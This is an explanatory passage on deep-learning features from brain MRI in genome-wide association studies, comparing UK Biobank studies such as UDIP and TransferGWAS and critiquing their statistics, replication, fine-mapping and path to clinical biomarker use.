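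To locate a feature in the brain, Patel, Xie and colleagues increased it by one standard deviation, left the other 127 unchanged, and had the network rebuild the scan. They did this for 500 people and used a paired t-test at each voxel to compare the rebuilt scans with and without the change. One feature was associated with rs13107325, a variant in the gene SLC39A8, and its map highlighted the putamen, pallidum and thalamus. Earlier UK Biobank research had also linked this locus to the putamen, as well as to the caudate, anterior cingulate cortex and cerebellum.

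The brightest area on these maps isn't necessarily where the scan changes most, because with 500 people, a t-test can give a very high value to a tiny but consistent change. Patel, Zhao and colleagues add that changing one feature can alter the whole rebuilt image. The autoencoder also captures the high-contrast ventricles better than low-contrast tissue. A direct check is to compare the original scans of people with zero, one and two copies of the variant. Patel, Xie and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing, but it should be manageable for a few important variants.

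The review by Patel, Zhao and colleagues covers five brain studies of this type, all using UK Biobank data. The first, UDIP, is the autoencoder study above. UDIP-FA applies the same method to white matter scans. Genetic InfoMax trains its network to match scans with genotypes. TransferGWAS uses networks trained on other images, and Champollion V0 describes the folds of one part of the cortex.

| Study | People in the main GWAS | People in the replication | Loci found | Replicated |
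|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDIP | 22,880 | 12,359 (T1) and 11,265 (T2) | 97 | 60 |
| UDIP-FA | 17,400 | 8,500 | 300 | 182 of 420 lead variants |
| Genetic InfoMax | 28,500 | None | 40 | Not tested |
| TransferGWAS | 36,311 | None for the main result | 289 | 70, in a separate analysis of 23,600 and 12,700 people |
| Champollion V0 | 36,000 | 5,395 | 14 | 1, at a lenient threshold |

The counts are a poor guide to which method is best. TransferGWAS tested only 20 features, so its threshold was less strict than UDIP's, and its sample was larger. Champollion's replication group was small and did not include white British participants, so a real locus could easily have failed to replicate.

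A locus can also be real but have little to do with the brain. TransferGWAS used one network trained on brain scans from ADNI and another trained on everyday photographs. Of its 289 loci, 144 already had known associations with heel bone density and 113 with height. The networks' features probably reflected general body size as well as brain structure.

In Genetic InfoMax, a network learns from people's genotypes which features of their scans to extract, so a GWAS on the same people will find associations that the training helped to create. Patel, Zhao and colleagues recommend using separate groups for training and for the GWAS.

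The features also change when researchers retrain the network. In *Supplemental Materials for Learning heritable multimodal brain representation via contrastive learning*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts and on different parts of the data. The features from T1 scans scored about 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Even so, one retrained network led to 32 loci and another to 36, with 26 in common. In *Learning dynamics of unsupervised deep learning reveal epoch-specific genetic architectures*, Islam, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the loci also depend on when training stops, and that combining features from several stages of training finds more loci.

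This instability matters less here than in an attribution map, because each locus has passed its own statistical test. A locus found with only one network may be real and fall just below the threshold with the other. Researchers still need to account for every network and training stage they try when they set the threshold.

### Predicting the genotype from the scan

In *A novel classification framework for genome-wide association study of whole brain MRI*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a person's genotype from a brain scan. If a network can separate people with at least one copy of a particular DNA letter from people with none, the variant is probably associated with something visible in the brain. The study used 1,009 ADNI participants and 313,267 variants. For each variant, they trained a small network on the middle slice of the brain in each of three directions.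 For the variants with the strongest results, Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, could then show which parts of the slice the network relied on.

They scored each network with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and kept the 500 best variants for each direction. The three lists contain 1,321 different variants, and 32 are on all three. These figures imply that two lists share about 70 variants on average, compared with 0.8 by chance. The overlap corrected for chance is 0.14. This is far above chance, but the three slices come from the same brains. If carriers of some variant happened to be older in this sample, the age difference could show in all three slices. Neighbouring variants may also account for part of the overlap.

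To test the top variants, Yu and colleagues trained each network 20 times with the true genotypes and 20 times with shuffled ones, then compared the scores with a t-test. The top variant, rs12354675, had an MCC of 0.25 and a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. This p-value is misleading because the test treats training runs as independent samples, so using 200 runs would make it far smaller without adding any participants.

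A fairer calculation uses the number of people as the sample size. Each test set had about 200 people, and an MCC of 0.25 in a sample that size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004. Among 313,267 variants, about 60 would reach an MCC that strong by chance in each direction. If the 20 runs used different test sets, the evidence would be stronger, but still much weaker than the published figure.

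Yu and colleagues also looked up the 1,321 variants in earlier GWAS and found that 65% were associated with at least one trait at p < 0.01. That threshold is very lenient for a search across many traits. A variant unrelated to any of 100 independent traits would still have a 63% chance of passing it for at least one. Testing the top variants in UK Biobank, with the list fixed in advance, would be far more informative.

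The output of such a network could also serve as a measurement. Alhasani, Ghose and colleagues, in *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Imaging Genetics*, derive "brain-genotype scores" from MRI to link genetic variation, brain structure and cognition. For example, a score for APOE might measure how much a person's brain resembles those of E4 carriers. To be convincing, the score would have to predict memory in people outside the training data better than age and the genotype itself do.

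Researchers can also define the genetic measure before they analyse the brain images. Chou, del Re and colleagues (2026) calculated polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many variants, for 14 neuropsychiatric disorders in 34,720 UK Biobank participants. They mapped how grey matter varies with each score and compared these maps with patient maps for eight disorders. A difference that appears in people with high genetic risk but no diagnosis is less likely to result from illness or medication.

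### From a replicated locus to clinical use

A replicated locus may contain dozens of correlated variants, and fine-mapping estimates which of them is responsible. In the simplest version, researchers assume that only one variant in the locus has an effect and calculate each candidate's probability from how well it explains the data. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, researchers need to keep all three to be at least 95% sure of including the right one. Two variants that people always inherit together get equal support, however large the sample. Data from people of other ancestries can help, because correlations between variants differ between ancestries.

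Colocalisation then tests whether two associations in the same place have the same cause. Suppose a locus is associated with both the size of the putamen and the activity of a nearby gene. One variant might affect both, or two neighbouring variants might each affect one. Only the first possibility supports the idea that the gene influences the putamen. Even then, researchers would want to edit the variant in cultured neurons to see whether the gene's activity changes. Patel, Zhao and colleagues report that almost no such experiments have been done for loci found with learned features.

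A brain measurement could reach the clinic as a biomarker without a known mechanism, but it must be repeatable in a single person. The reliability of resting-state connectivity is poor to modest. If 30% of the variation in a connection is stable from one scan to the next, its correlation with a disease will be about 55% of what a perfect measurement would show. The Human Connectome Project scanned each participant for about an hour to reduce this problem, but few hospitals could offer that to every patient.

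The FDA's process for qualifying biomarkers for use in drug development has three stages. The developer first submits a letter of intent, which describes the biomarker, the need for it and its context of use. Next comes a qualification plan, which sets out the existing evidence, the gaps in it and the studies that would fill them. The full qualification package then reports the results, including those of analytical and clinical validation. A score from a fusion network would also need software that stays fixed, since retraining can change both the score and its map. For Alzheimer's disease, the score would have to add information beyond age, APOE status and hippocampal volume, which doctors can already measure.
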